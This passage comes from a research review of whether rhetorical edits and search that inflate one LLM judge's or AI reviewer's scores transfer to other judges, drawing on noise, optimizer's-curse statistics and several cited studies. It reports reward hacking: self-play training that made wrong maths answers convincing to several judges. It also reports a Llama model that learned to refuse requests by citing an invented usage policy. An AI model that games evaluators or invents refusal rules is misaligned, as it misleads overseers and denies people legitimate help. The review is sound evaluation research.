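Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts, so it doesn't establish a preference for short answers, but it is still far from Llama's +0.44. The two judges that appear in both studies, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured length in both. The two that didn't favour it, GPT-4o and Claude, were not among Yang and colleagues' judges, so their finding may not generalise beyond the five judges they tested. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that one of the four judges it compared, Skywork, showed no length bias.

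All five of Soumik's judges favoured Markdown, though GPT-4o only slightly. Gains from adding Markdown should therefore transfer between most of these judges, while gains from padding should transfer from Llama to Gemini but not to Claude.

### Edits that no judge selected

Yang and colleagues' test can't separate a judge's tastes from the effects of the search, because the search had already selected the answers for one judge. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared tastes more cleanly by giving every judge the same edits, chosen without looking at any scores. It used 120 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rewrote whole papers and were told to preserve the methods and reported results. They changed six aspects of the rhetoric, such as how assertively a paper presents its novelty, each in two opposite directions.

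The five AI reviewers mostly agreed in rating versions that emphasised the evidence and novelty above versions that played them down. But they differed in how much higher they rated a rewritten paper than the original, and sometimes in whether they rated it higher at all. The next table shows the average change in rating when the rewriting model pushed all six aspects in the favourable direction at once.

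| Reviewer | Rewritten by Opus 4.8 | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.46 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

GPT-5 mini's ratings of the Opus papers rose five times as much as GPT-5.5's. The reviewers also agreed more about which papers were good than about which papers benefited from rewriting. This is good evidence that judges differ in taste even without a search, and it comes from newer models than BITE's. But all five average ratings of the Opus papers rose, so the reviewers differed mostly in how much their ratings increased. In the linear model, this corresponds to weight vectors that point in broadly similar directions but have different lengths.

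### How much of the gain the profiles explain

The regression profiles can explain BITE's gains only if the 18 features account for much of the rise in score. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues casts doubt on this. They trained a model to predict a judge's score from style alone, then subtracted style's predicted contribution from each answer's score. This correction should have removed most of the gains if they came from the 18 features.

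A non-linear correction based on all 18 features removed only between 1% and 10% of BITE's gain across the two benchmarks and both kinds of judging. On AlpacaEval, 2.16 points of the 2.19-point pointwise gain remained. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than these features capture. If they are right, the gains could still come from one judge's peculiar tastes, but the profiles would describe only a small part of what the search exploits.

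However, the correction may have been weak. It predicts the scores of whole answers, which depend mostly on how good the answers are, so the effect of style could be hard to detect. The regression should be more sensitive because it compares versions of the same answer.

The search also probably does not need to learn a judge's profile. A version of BITE that picks edits at random achieved 87% to 98% of the full method's average gain, depending on the benchmark, the kind of judging and the type of question. This version still keeps the answers that the judge scores highest, so its results can fit that judge's tastes. But any such fit must then come mostly from this selection, not from learning which edits work.

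The tastes that a search exploits may not be stable even within one model. Yang and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of the judge's instructions and had the judge use one at random for each score. BITE's average gain fell by 43%, from 3.11 points to 1.77, although the model was the same. Some of what the search exploits may depend on the wording of the prompt, or switching between prompts may have made the scores noisier and the search less effective. In either case, a similar loss between two different models would not prove that they have different tastes.

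### Noise and ceilings in the second judge's scores

Transfer rates can be low even when judges have identical tastes. Yang and colleagues count only a strictly higher score as a success, so a tie is a failure. They do not mention averaging repeated pointwise scores in the transfer test, so the result for an answer can depend on two noisy whole-number scores.

Suppose a second judge gives an answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 or an 8 with probability 0.2 each. If it scores the same answer twice, the second score will be strictly higher 28% of the time. Now suppose the search improves every answer by this judge's standards, adding one point to its score half of the time. Every answer's average score rises by half a point, but the measured success rate is only 50%. Noise can therefore produce successes where there was no gain and make a universal gain look like a partial one.

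The scoring ceiling lowers the rates further. An answer that the second judge already scores at 9 out of 9 can't succeed. The original answers on AlpacaEval averaged 6.35 with a standard deviation of 2.72, a spread wide enough to suggest that many already had very high scores. Even when the search raises the target judge's score, the second judge's score may have had no room to rise.

The gain can depend heavily on the starting score. In the study of rewritten papers, Li, Wang and colleagues grouped the papers by each reviewer's original rating. Those that started between 1 and 3 gained 1.42 points on average from the favourable rewriting, while those that started between 8 and 10 lost 0.88. They note that this may partly reflect the limits of the scale and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the next time. A stricter prompt lowered Gemini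 3.5 Flash-Lite's average rating of the original papers from 7.7 to 6.5, and its average gain from the Opus rewrites rose from 0.23 to 0.70. The same prompt lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's original ratings even more, from 6.9 to 4.8, but its gain shrank from 0.46 to 0.34, so room to rise isn't the only factor.

To separate these effects from differences in taste, the target judge would have to score its own winning answers again. The heatmap doesn't include this second scoring. It shows 100% where the target judge and the second judge are the same only because the test starts with answers that had already succeeded with that judge. Some of them would probably fail if scored again, and only the gap between that lower success rate and the rates for other judges would measure how much the judges differ.

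## The view that choosing the highest noisy score explains the loss

If the target judge scores the winning text again, the new score will on average be lower, because the search picked that text partly because it happened to get a high score. The judge in the earlier example gives an answer a 7 on 60% of calls, a 6 on 20% and an 8 on 20%. If it scores the same answer 25 times, the chance of at least one 8 is 99.6%. A search that started from a 7 and kept the highest score would therefore almost always report a one-point gain even though the text had not changed, and a second judge would on average show no gain.

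On the statistical view, much of the loss between judges comes from choosing the version with the highest noisy score. This explanation requires only that judges' scores for different versions of a text be imperfectly correlated, not that the judges have odd preferences.

### The optimizer's curse

The idea comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when an analyst picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

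*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because the analyst chose the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate averages zero.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it averages 1.54. Equally good options are the worst case because only luck separates them. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average drops to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which they attributed to an error in their simulation.) An error that all the options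 share does no harm because it doesn't affect the choice, so a judge that overrates every version of a paper by one point adds nothing to the search's gain.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied similar reasoning to reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. In their simplest account, the proxy's score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both are normal, a text that the proxy scores d points above average will on average have a gold score that is above average by only

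d × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Smith and Winkler use the same logic to correct for the optimizer's curse. They treat the estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down.

### Splitting a score into four parts

The same reasoning gives a formula for the retained gain. Suppose a helper model writes n versions of a text independently, judge A scores each version once, and the search keeps the highest. A version's score, measured from the average version, is

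A = q + s + a + e

- q is the version's real quality.
- s is the effect of tastes that A shares with the second judge, B.
- a is the effect of tastes peculiar to A.
- e is sampling noise, which changes on every call.

B's score is q + s + b + f, where b and f are B's own peculiar tastes and noise. Assume that all these parts are independent and normally distributed, and that both judges use the same scale. The two scores have only q and s in common, so

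Cov(A, B) = Var(q) + Var(s)

Var(A) = Var(q) + Var(s) + Var(a) + Var(e)

Let m(n) be the average height of the best of n draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. Smith and Winkler's 0.85 and 1.54 are m(3) and m(10), and m(32) is about 2.07. If σ_A is the standard deviation of A's scores, the winner's average gain with A is

gain with A = σ_A m(n)

As in the formula for the gold score, a version that is d points above average with A will on average be d × Cov(A, B) / Var(A) points above average with B. Setting d to σ_A m(n) gives

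gain with B = m(n) Cov(A, B) / σ_A

Dividing the second gain by the first gives

retained gain = Cov(A, B) / Var(A)

Under these assumptions, searching over more versions raises both gains in proportion, so the retained gain stays the same. If the two judges' scores also vary equally, the retained gain equals their within-instance correlation.

Here is an example with invented variances and 32 versions:

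| Part of A's score | Variance | Share of the winner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Taste shared with B | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Taste peculiar to A | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Sampling noise | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.07 |

The gain reported by the search is 2.07 points. Scoring the winner again with judge A removes the luck and lowers the gain to 1.45. With judge B the gain is 0.62, the sum of the first two rows, which is 30% of the reported gain. Only 0.21 points reflect a better text.

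In the formula, a lasting quirk of A has the same effect as a lucky draw, since neither raises B's score. The statistical view and the view that judges have peculiar tastes therefore differ mainly on how much variance each contributes to A's scores. Having A score the winning text again would separate the quirk from the luck.

### Averaging several scores

Kaneko's search averages eight ratings per paraphrase. In the example, this would cut the noise variance from 0.3 to 0.3/8, or about 0.04, and the total variance to about 0.74.

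| | One score per version | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with A during the search | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Gain when A scores the winner again | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| Gain with B | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gain in quality | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Retained gain | 30% | 41% |

Averaging scores lowers the gain that the search reports but raises the lasting gains. It can't raise the share of the gain retained above 0.3/0.7, or 43%, because it doesn't remove the preferences specific to A. Noise therefore accounts for less than half of the loss in this example.

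The retained gain also differs from the size of the gain with B. Averaging eight scores for each of 32 versions takes 256 queries. If the search instead used those queries to score 256 versions once each, the retained gain would stay at 30%, but the gain with B would be about 0.85 because there would be more versions to choose from.

### How noisy LLM judges are

Measured noise varies a lot with the judge, the task and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

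LLM judgements of chatbot answers, the material in most of the BITE experiments, can be especially noisy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave identical scores in all three runs for 94% of items, yet its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with a second judge's. With one judge this consistent, sampling noise can explain very little of such a large disagreement.

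In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured noise in 12 judges that scored 2,377 student essays at temperature 0.7, generally three times each. He measured it as dependability, the share of the variance in a judge's scores that would persist if the judge scored the essays again. All 12 judges reached 0.80 with one or two calls per essay. Averaging more calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate, much as averaging in the example does not remove A's peculiar biases.

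A dependability of 0.80 describes scores for essays by different students. Versions of one text differ much less, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation in their scores. Suppose that 20% of the variance in a judge's scores is noise, and that a quarter of the remaining 80% comes from differences between versions of the same text. Those differences would also account for 20% of the total, so half of the variation among versions would be noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar problem when comparing models. It had GPT-4o mini score each item ten times, and the noise was small relative to the full spread of the models' scores but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

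Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the noise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates among the remaining causes. Temperature 0 may also hide noise by making it repeatable. A trivial edit, such as changing a comma, could arbitrarily move the score up or down, and the judge would give the same score every time. A search can select versions that gained in this way, and their scores would stay high when A scores them again. The formula counts these reactions as taste peculiar to A, even though they are arbitrary. They could partly explain the 43% drop in BITE's gain when the judge's instructions varied from call to call.

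### Agreement across texts and within one

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why a high correlation between two judges often doesn't mean that gains will transfer. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset.

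Across all the answers, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Landesberg then had the judge pick the best of each four and measured the recovery:

recovery = (reference score of the judge's pick − average of a random pick) / (best available reference score − average of a random pick)

The judge's picks recovered 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

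The two correlations differ because most of the variance lies between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge's scores can match the reference scores on this difference even if the judge can't tell which answer to a given prompt is better. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts, and the within-prompt weight is √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22. Agreement within prompts contributes only 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. A judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt at all would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

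A search over one text compares only versions written for the same prompt. The subject and the author's ability stay roughly the same across versions, so two judges' agreement about those qualities doesn't help a gain with one judge carry over to the other.

Ties made selection even harder. GPT-5 could give 101 different scores but gave only about 20, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got equal scores. In Landesberg's simulation, coarser scales reduced recovery from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 possible values and 40.8% with five.

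Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg derives that recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation if scores are normally distributed and never tie. The two are within six percentage points of each other for all five judges, so the normal model fits well here. These results are relevant to transfer because the retained gain equals the same correlation if the judge's scores and the reference scores also vary equally.

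A smaller test used GPT-5.2 as the reference, so it compared one LLM judge with another. GPT-5 mini recovered 52%, with an overall correlation with GPT-5.2 of 0.84 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.54. But GPT-4.1 nano recovered only 2% despite a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, so the formula can also fail badly.

Sampling noise seems to have been a minor cause of the low recovery. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The judging format mattered more in some tests. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones. But in a smaller test where GPT-5 compared all four answers in pairs, recovery was 68.6%, against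 79.8% with separate scores.

None of these answers had been optimised by a search, and Landesberg explicitly leaves repeated optimisation out of scope. The study therefore supports the formula for a single choice among ordinary answers, but it can't show what happens after 25 rounds of editing.

### Keeping the best of random edits

Yang and colleagues compared BITE with the version that picks its edits at random and with two simpler baselines. One baseline rewrites the answer once for fluency and clarity, and the other repeats that rewrite for 25 rounds and keeps the best versions. The table gives the average rise in pointwise score.

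| Method | AlpacaEval, objective | AlpacaEval, subjective | Arena-Hard, objective | Arena-Hard, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated rewrites | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random edits | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

On objective AlpacaEval questions, random edits added 2.73 points, and learning which edits work added only 0.12 more. This fits the statistical view well, since almost all of the gain came from trying varied edits and keeping whichever scored highest.

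However, the comparison doesn't show that the winners were merely lucky, since selection can also fit a text to the judge's consistent preferences. For both methods, the reported score is the highest seen during the search, so it includes any lucky noise. The random version also builds on answers kept from earlier steps, so its result isn't the best of 25 independent versions.

The formula measures gains from the average version, so it leaves out the average version's own gain over the original, which was large here. The single rewrite raised the score by 1.38 points, about half of BITE's rise, with almost no opportunity for lucky selection. If a plain rewrite also raises the second judge's score, the share of the gain retained could be much higher than Cov(A, B) / Var(A).

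Kaneko's paper-review experiments suggest another kind of limit on how much luck can explain. A baseline that wrote as many paraphrases as the full method, but without seeing any scores, gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. If it picked its winners from equally noisy ratings, its gain already includes about as much luck as the full method's. The full method gained 0.6 to 2.7 points under the same four review forms, so luck can explain only a small part of its larger gains.

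### Where the normal model fails

In the normal model, the second judge's average score can't fall as the search grows, provided that Cov(A, B) is positive. Gao and colleagues found that it can. They had proxy reward models choose the best of up to 60,000 answers, and the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

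where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Since d grows very slowly, from 1.6 at n = 32 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, reaching the peak can take a lot of candidates.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches texts unlike those the proxy learned from and the proxy's scores no longer track the gold score. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. If the same happens between two LLM judges, the retained gain would shrink as the search grows instead of staying constant. But the proxies were small GPT-3-style models trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, and today's LLM judges may behave differently.

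More recent work gives the normal model more support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A theory that treats answers as independent normal draws predicts that the highest achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains. This is weaker evidence for normality than it looks, because a curve in log M fitted almost as well. The large model's scores were also skewed towards low values in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely.

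Repeated search also departs from the model because each round edits the winners of earlier rounds. An edited text keeps much of its parent's quality and style, but the judge scores it with fresh noise, so the parent's luck doesn't carry over. Suppose the search in the example runs for three rounds, writing 32 new versions of the last winner each time, with the same variances. The lasting gain with A grows by 1.45 points a round, while the luck of the final winner stays at 0.62. After three rounds, A's reported gain is 4.97 points and B's gain is 1.86, so the retained gain rises from 30% to 37%.

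More rounds therefore reduce the share of the gain that comes from luck, but they also move the text further from the ordinary range. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that scorers can stop agreeing on text outside that range. Scoring the text with a second judge after each round would show which effect is larger for LLM judges.

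## The view that the gains exploit weaknesses judges share

In the formula for the retained gain, any gain that comes from a preference two judges share carries over from one to the other. Kaneko argues that these shared preferences are the important ones. On this view, a paraphrase raises an AI reviewer's rating by exploiting weaknesses that many language models have, so it will raise other AI reviewers' ratings too.

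### Kaneko's transfer test

In this test, each of Kaneko's three AI reviewers served as both target judge and second judge. After the search rewrote a paper's abstract to suit one reviewer, a different reviewer rated the paper with the new abstract. The table gives average ratings across the five conference review forms. The original papers averaged 2.7.

| Model | Same reviewer | Different reviewer | Retained gain |
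|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

For GPT-4o, the retained gain is 0.8/1.5. Across all three rows, different reviewers gave back about half of the gain.

These percentages are rough. The published ratings are rounded to one decimal place, so Gemini's 31% could be anything from 25% to 38%. The averages also mix review forms with different scales, so a point on ICLR's long scale counts as much as a point on ACL's short one. If gains transfer better at some conferences than at others, the forms with long scales have too much influence on the result. Kaneko converts the ratings to a common range in another analysis, but not in this one.

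Kaneko concludes that the search exploits shared vulnerabilities "rather than overfitting to model-specific characteristics". The table supports the claim that reviewers share weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, since half of the gain disappeared when the reviewer changed.

Some of the transferred gain may also have little to do with the search. The baseline without scores gained about 0.4 points on average, while the optimised abstracts gained 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1 points with a different reviewer. For Gemini, most of the transferred gain could therefore come from simply having a language model rewrite the abstract.

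A test of a possible defence also suggests that part of the gain depends on exact wording. When Kaneko had the optimised abstracts paraphrased again, the ratings fell part of the way back to their original level. They also fell, though less, when only other paragraphs of the paper changed. If the gain came from a weakness that all reviewers share, it should not depend so much on the wording of an unrelated paragraph.

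### Self-preference is a separate effect

Self-preference (a model favouring its own text) depends on which model wrote the paraphrase, while transfer depends on which reviewer's scores guided the search. The two are easy to confuse because the same three models served as both writers and reviewers. If GPT-4o writes a paraphrase in a search guided by Gemini's scores and then rates it highly, the rating could come from either effect.

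In Kaneko's analysis, paraphrases gained more when the helper model and the reviewer were the same model. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and Claude but slight for Gemini. This doesn't prove that reviewers give higher scores to their own style, because a helper may also be better at predicting what a copy of itself will reward.

How well the transfer test rules out self-preference depends on what its rows represent, which the paper doesn't make clear. They probably represent helper models, because the same-reviewer averages closely match the averages for each helper in the main results. If so, each row covers three combinations with the same reviewer and six with a different reviewer. The helper's own model gives the rating in one of the three and two of the six. That is a third of each group, so a fixed bonus for a model's own text would raise both averages equally and couldn't explain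 the difference between them.

Self-preference would still inflate the retained gain a little. If it added 0.1 points to both averages for GPT-4o, the retained gain without it would be 0.7/1.4, or 50% instead of 53%. If the rows instead represent target judges that also wrote their own paraphrases, self-preference would lower the retained gain, because it would raise scores only in the same-reviewer column.

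Paraphrases by OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 would give a cleaner test because neither model served as a reviewer, but the paper doesn't report how well the gains from those paraphrases transferred.

### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

The shared-weakness view assumes that the reviewers were wrong to raise their ratings. To check this, Kaneko had three PhD students compare 64 optimised abstracts with the originals. They rated the similarity in meaning from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that some claims or details had changed. The three students' average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 for the optimised abstracts, and 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 for ordinary paraphrases. The search therefore changed the meaning no more than ordinary paraphrasing does. But if no abstract got a 0, an average of 1.7 means about 30% got a 1, so small changes in content were fairly common.

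Kaneko also compared the AI ratings with the scores human reviewers gave the same papers at ICLR 2025. The AI ratings of the original papers were 0.4 points below the human scores on average. After the search, they were 0.9 to 1.9 points above, depending on the helper model. Kaneko takes this as a sign of inflated ratings.

The human reviewers had read only the original abstracts, so we don't know how they would have rated the new ones, and this weakens the comparison. The starting gap of −0.4 may also come partly from the choice of papers, since using only those with low AI ratings favours papers that the AI reviewer had underrated.

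### Rewriting whole papers

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed BITE, provide newer evidence in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, using a search that revises one paper at a time. The search can rewrite a paper's framing, related work and discussion, but not its data, equations or results. In each of up to eight rounds, the helper model reads the reviewer's comments, chooses from more than 20 rewriting strategies and produces a new version, which the reviewer reviews three times. Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points on a 1-to-10 scale across three reviewers.

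For the transfer test, each reviewer rated papers that the search had optimised for the other two:

| Search guided by | Rise with Sonnet 4 | Rise with Sonnet 4.5 | Rise with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average rating rose by 1.42 points with the target judge and 0.88 with a second judge, so 62% of the gain carried over. Every judge raised its rating in every combination, as the shared-weakness view predicts.

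The individual retained gains vary enormously. Sonnet 4.5 kept 47% of the gain from papers optimised for Sonnet 4, while Sonnet 4 gave papers optimised for Sonnet 4.5 a rise 1.6 times as large as the target judge's own. The reason is that Sonnet 4's ratings move more easily. In the linear model of judges' tastes, we can remove this effect by multiplying the retained gains in the two directions and taking the square root. How strongly each judge reacts and how large each search's edits are then cancel out, leaving cos θ, the similarity of the two judges' tastes:

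| Pair of judges | Retained gain in each direction | Estimated cos θ |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 47% and 161% | 0.87 |
| Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini | 23% and 116% | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 56% and 16% | 0.30 |

By this estimate, the two Claude models have very similar preferences, and each shares some but not most of them with GPT-5 mini. This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that the vulnerability is structural and not specific to a model.

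The sample was probably tiny, since all nine rises are whole multiples of 1/15, as we would expect from three whole-number ratings for each of five papers. The rise of 2.27 with Sonnet 4 is much larger than the 1.47 in the main experiment, so these papers weren't typical. The direction of the result is believable, but the estimates of cos θ could easily change with more papers.

Self-preference is a bigger problem here than in Kaneko's test, because the helper model was always the same as the target judge. Sonnet 4, for example, wrote the text in the searches it guided. Yang, Sha and colleagues attribute the target judge's advantage to self-preference. If they are right, the 62% figure understates how well the gains transfer. But the figure could also overstate it, because Sonnet 4.5 was not a fully independent second judge. It compared the reviews in every search and helped decide which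 versions to keep. This didn't help much with papers optimised for GPT-5 mini, which gained only 0.13 points with Sonnet 4.5.

Luck in selection can explain very little of the loss. Repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points. Even if the search had kept the best of eight equally good versions, each rated three times, luck would have added only about 0.28/√3 × 1.42, or 0.23 points.

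Changing the review form reduced the gain less than changing the model did. When Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the same ICLR-optimised papers under the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines, its ratings rose by 0.60 and 0.53 points on scales that the paper gives as 1 to 6. As a share of the scale, these rises were 90% and 80% of the rise under the ICLR guidelines. BITE, by contrast, lost 43% of its gain when the judge's instructions varied during the search.

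The meaning of these papers changed more than the meaning of Kaneko's abstracts. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and only 20 pairs met the paper's threshold for preserved meaning. On how well meaning was preserved, the experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. The reviewers may therefore have given some of the higher ratings because the claims were bolder. A careful reviewer should not reward a bolder claim without new evidence, so this could still be a shared weakness, but it would involve the claims themselves and not only their presentation.

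### Training on one's own verdicts

There is also evidence from training a model rather than searching over a single text. Wang cites an earlier self-play experiment, from July 2026, in which the same model wrote and judged the answers, and its answers became "more convincing, not more correct".

The model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. It was then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question to prefer the accepted one. On unseen questions, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

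Judges from other model families then scored the answers. After the training, Llama accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%. Neither had supplied any of the training signal, so the model had learned to make errors that also convinced other judges.

The share of wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% in a smaller sample of 128 questions. If the samples are comparable, Llama's rise was about 40% of Qwen's and Gemma's was about two thirds. Gemma's result is more striking because its share could have risen by at most 24 percentage points.

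A repeat of the experiment with Gemma as the model in training gives even stronger evidence. In three of five runs, Gemma learned to fool itself, and the share of its wrong answers that it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Qwen rescored the answers from two of these runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose by about as much, from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. In a run where Gemma had not learned to fool itself, Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers fell slightly, to 31%, so training alone doesn't explain why Qwen accepted more wrong answers in the other two.

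However, the answers also grew longer in the runs that fooled the judges, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The judges' common weakness could partly be a preference for longer answers, which Yang and colleagues had already found in all five of their judges.

The Qwen experiment's setup also produced many errors. The model was told to give only a final answer and a short trace, with its reasoning mode switched off. It solves 93% of these problems when it can reason first. The many wrong answers gave training plenty of chances to find convincing ones.

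All of these results concern habits learned across many questions, so they don't tell us how much of a per-instance gain will transfer.

Liu and colleagues also found transfer after training, but with a different weakness. Their Llama model learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and declare the refusal appropriate. In creative writing, it beat the baseline model in about 90% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. It also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, although this is less surprising because the training judge was itself trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and reasoning.

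### Choosing the best of 16 programs

The second part of the July experiment involved no training and was closer to a search. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. A judge then picked a program it rated correct, and hidden tests checked whether it worked.

The measure was the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, the gap grew from 20 percentage points with one candidate to 59 with 16. It grew because the judge accepted more of the chosen programs, while the share that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

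The experiment then repeated this with other judges and the same 1,920 programs. With 16 candidates, the gap was 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 52 points for Gemma. Each judge made its own choice from the pool, and the measure used that judge's verdict on its own choice. Gemma didn't score the programs that Qwen had chosen, so the gaps don't measure transfer. The result shows that selection can mislead several judges separately, which could happen even if every judge chose a different wrong program.

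A test of transfer would need to compare Gemma's scores for the programs Qwen chose with its scores for programs picked at random. The judges accepted the same wrong programs more often than chance would predict, which gives some reason to expect that part of the gain would carry over, but how much is unknown.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Llama's gap was −11 points under a strict prompt and +72 points under a more lenient one. Judges may share a weakness, but a few words in the prompt can determine whether a particular judge shows it.

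### Why judges would accept the same errors

The proposed explanation is that a judge without a reference answer rates how plausible an answer looks, not whether it is correct. If several judges do this, making a wrong answer look more plausible will raise the score each of them gives it.

Other research supports the first part of this explanation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and notes that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all make. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judge models and found that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. It argues that this happens because most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

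A simple model shows how this leads to transfer. Let s be an answer's plausibility, and let q_A(s) and q_B(s) be the probabilities that judges A and B accept it. If the search raises plausibility from s0 to s*, then

retained gain = (q_B(s*) − q_B(s0)) / (q_A(s*) − q_A(s0))

If both judges' probabilities of acceptance rise with plausibility, s, the retained gain is positive. But it can be small, because B's probability may rise only slightly over the range of plausibility where A's rises sharply. For example, if a search raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.90 and B's from 0.20 to 0.30, the retained gain is only 25%.

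Another result from the July experiment fits this explanation. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted almost none of the wrong answers. The judge could evidently solve the problems, so its earlier mistakes came from how it used the answer shown.

Something similar may happen when an AI reviews papers, although papers have no single correct answer. In an example from Yang, Sha and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 first criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The search added a passage calling the datasets "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then repeated the phrase as a strength, though it still criticised the narrow scope. The overall rating rose from 3 to 6. If other reviewers also accept a paper's description of itself, such changes should raise their ratings too.

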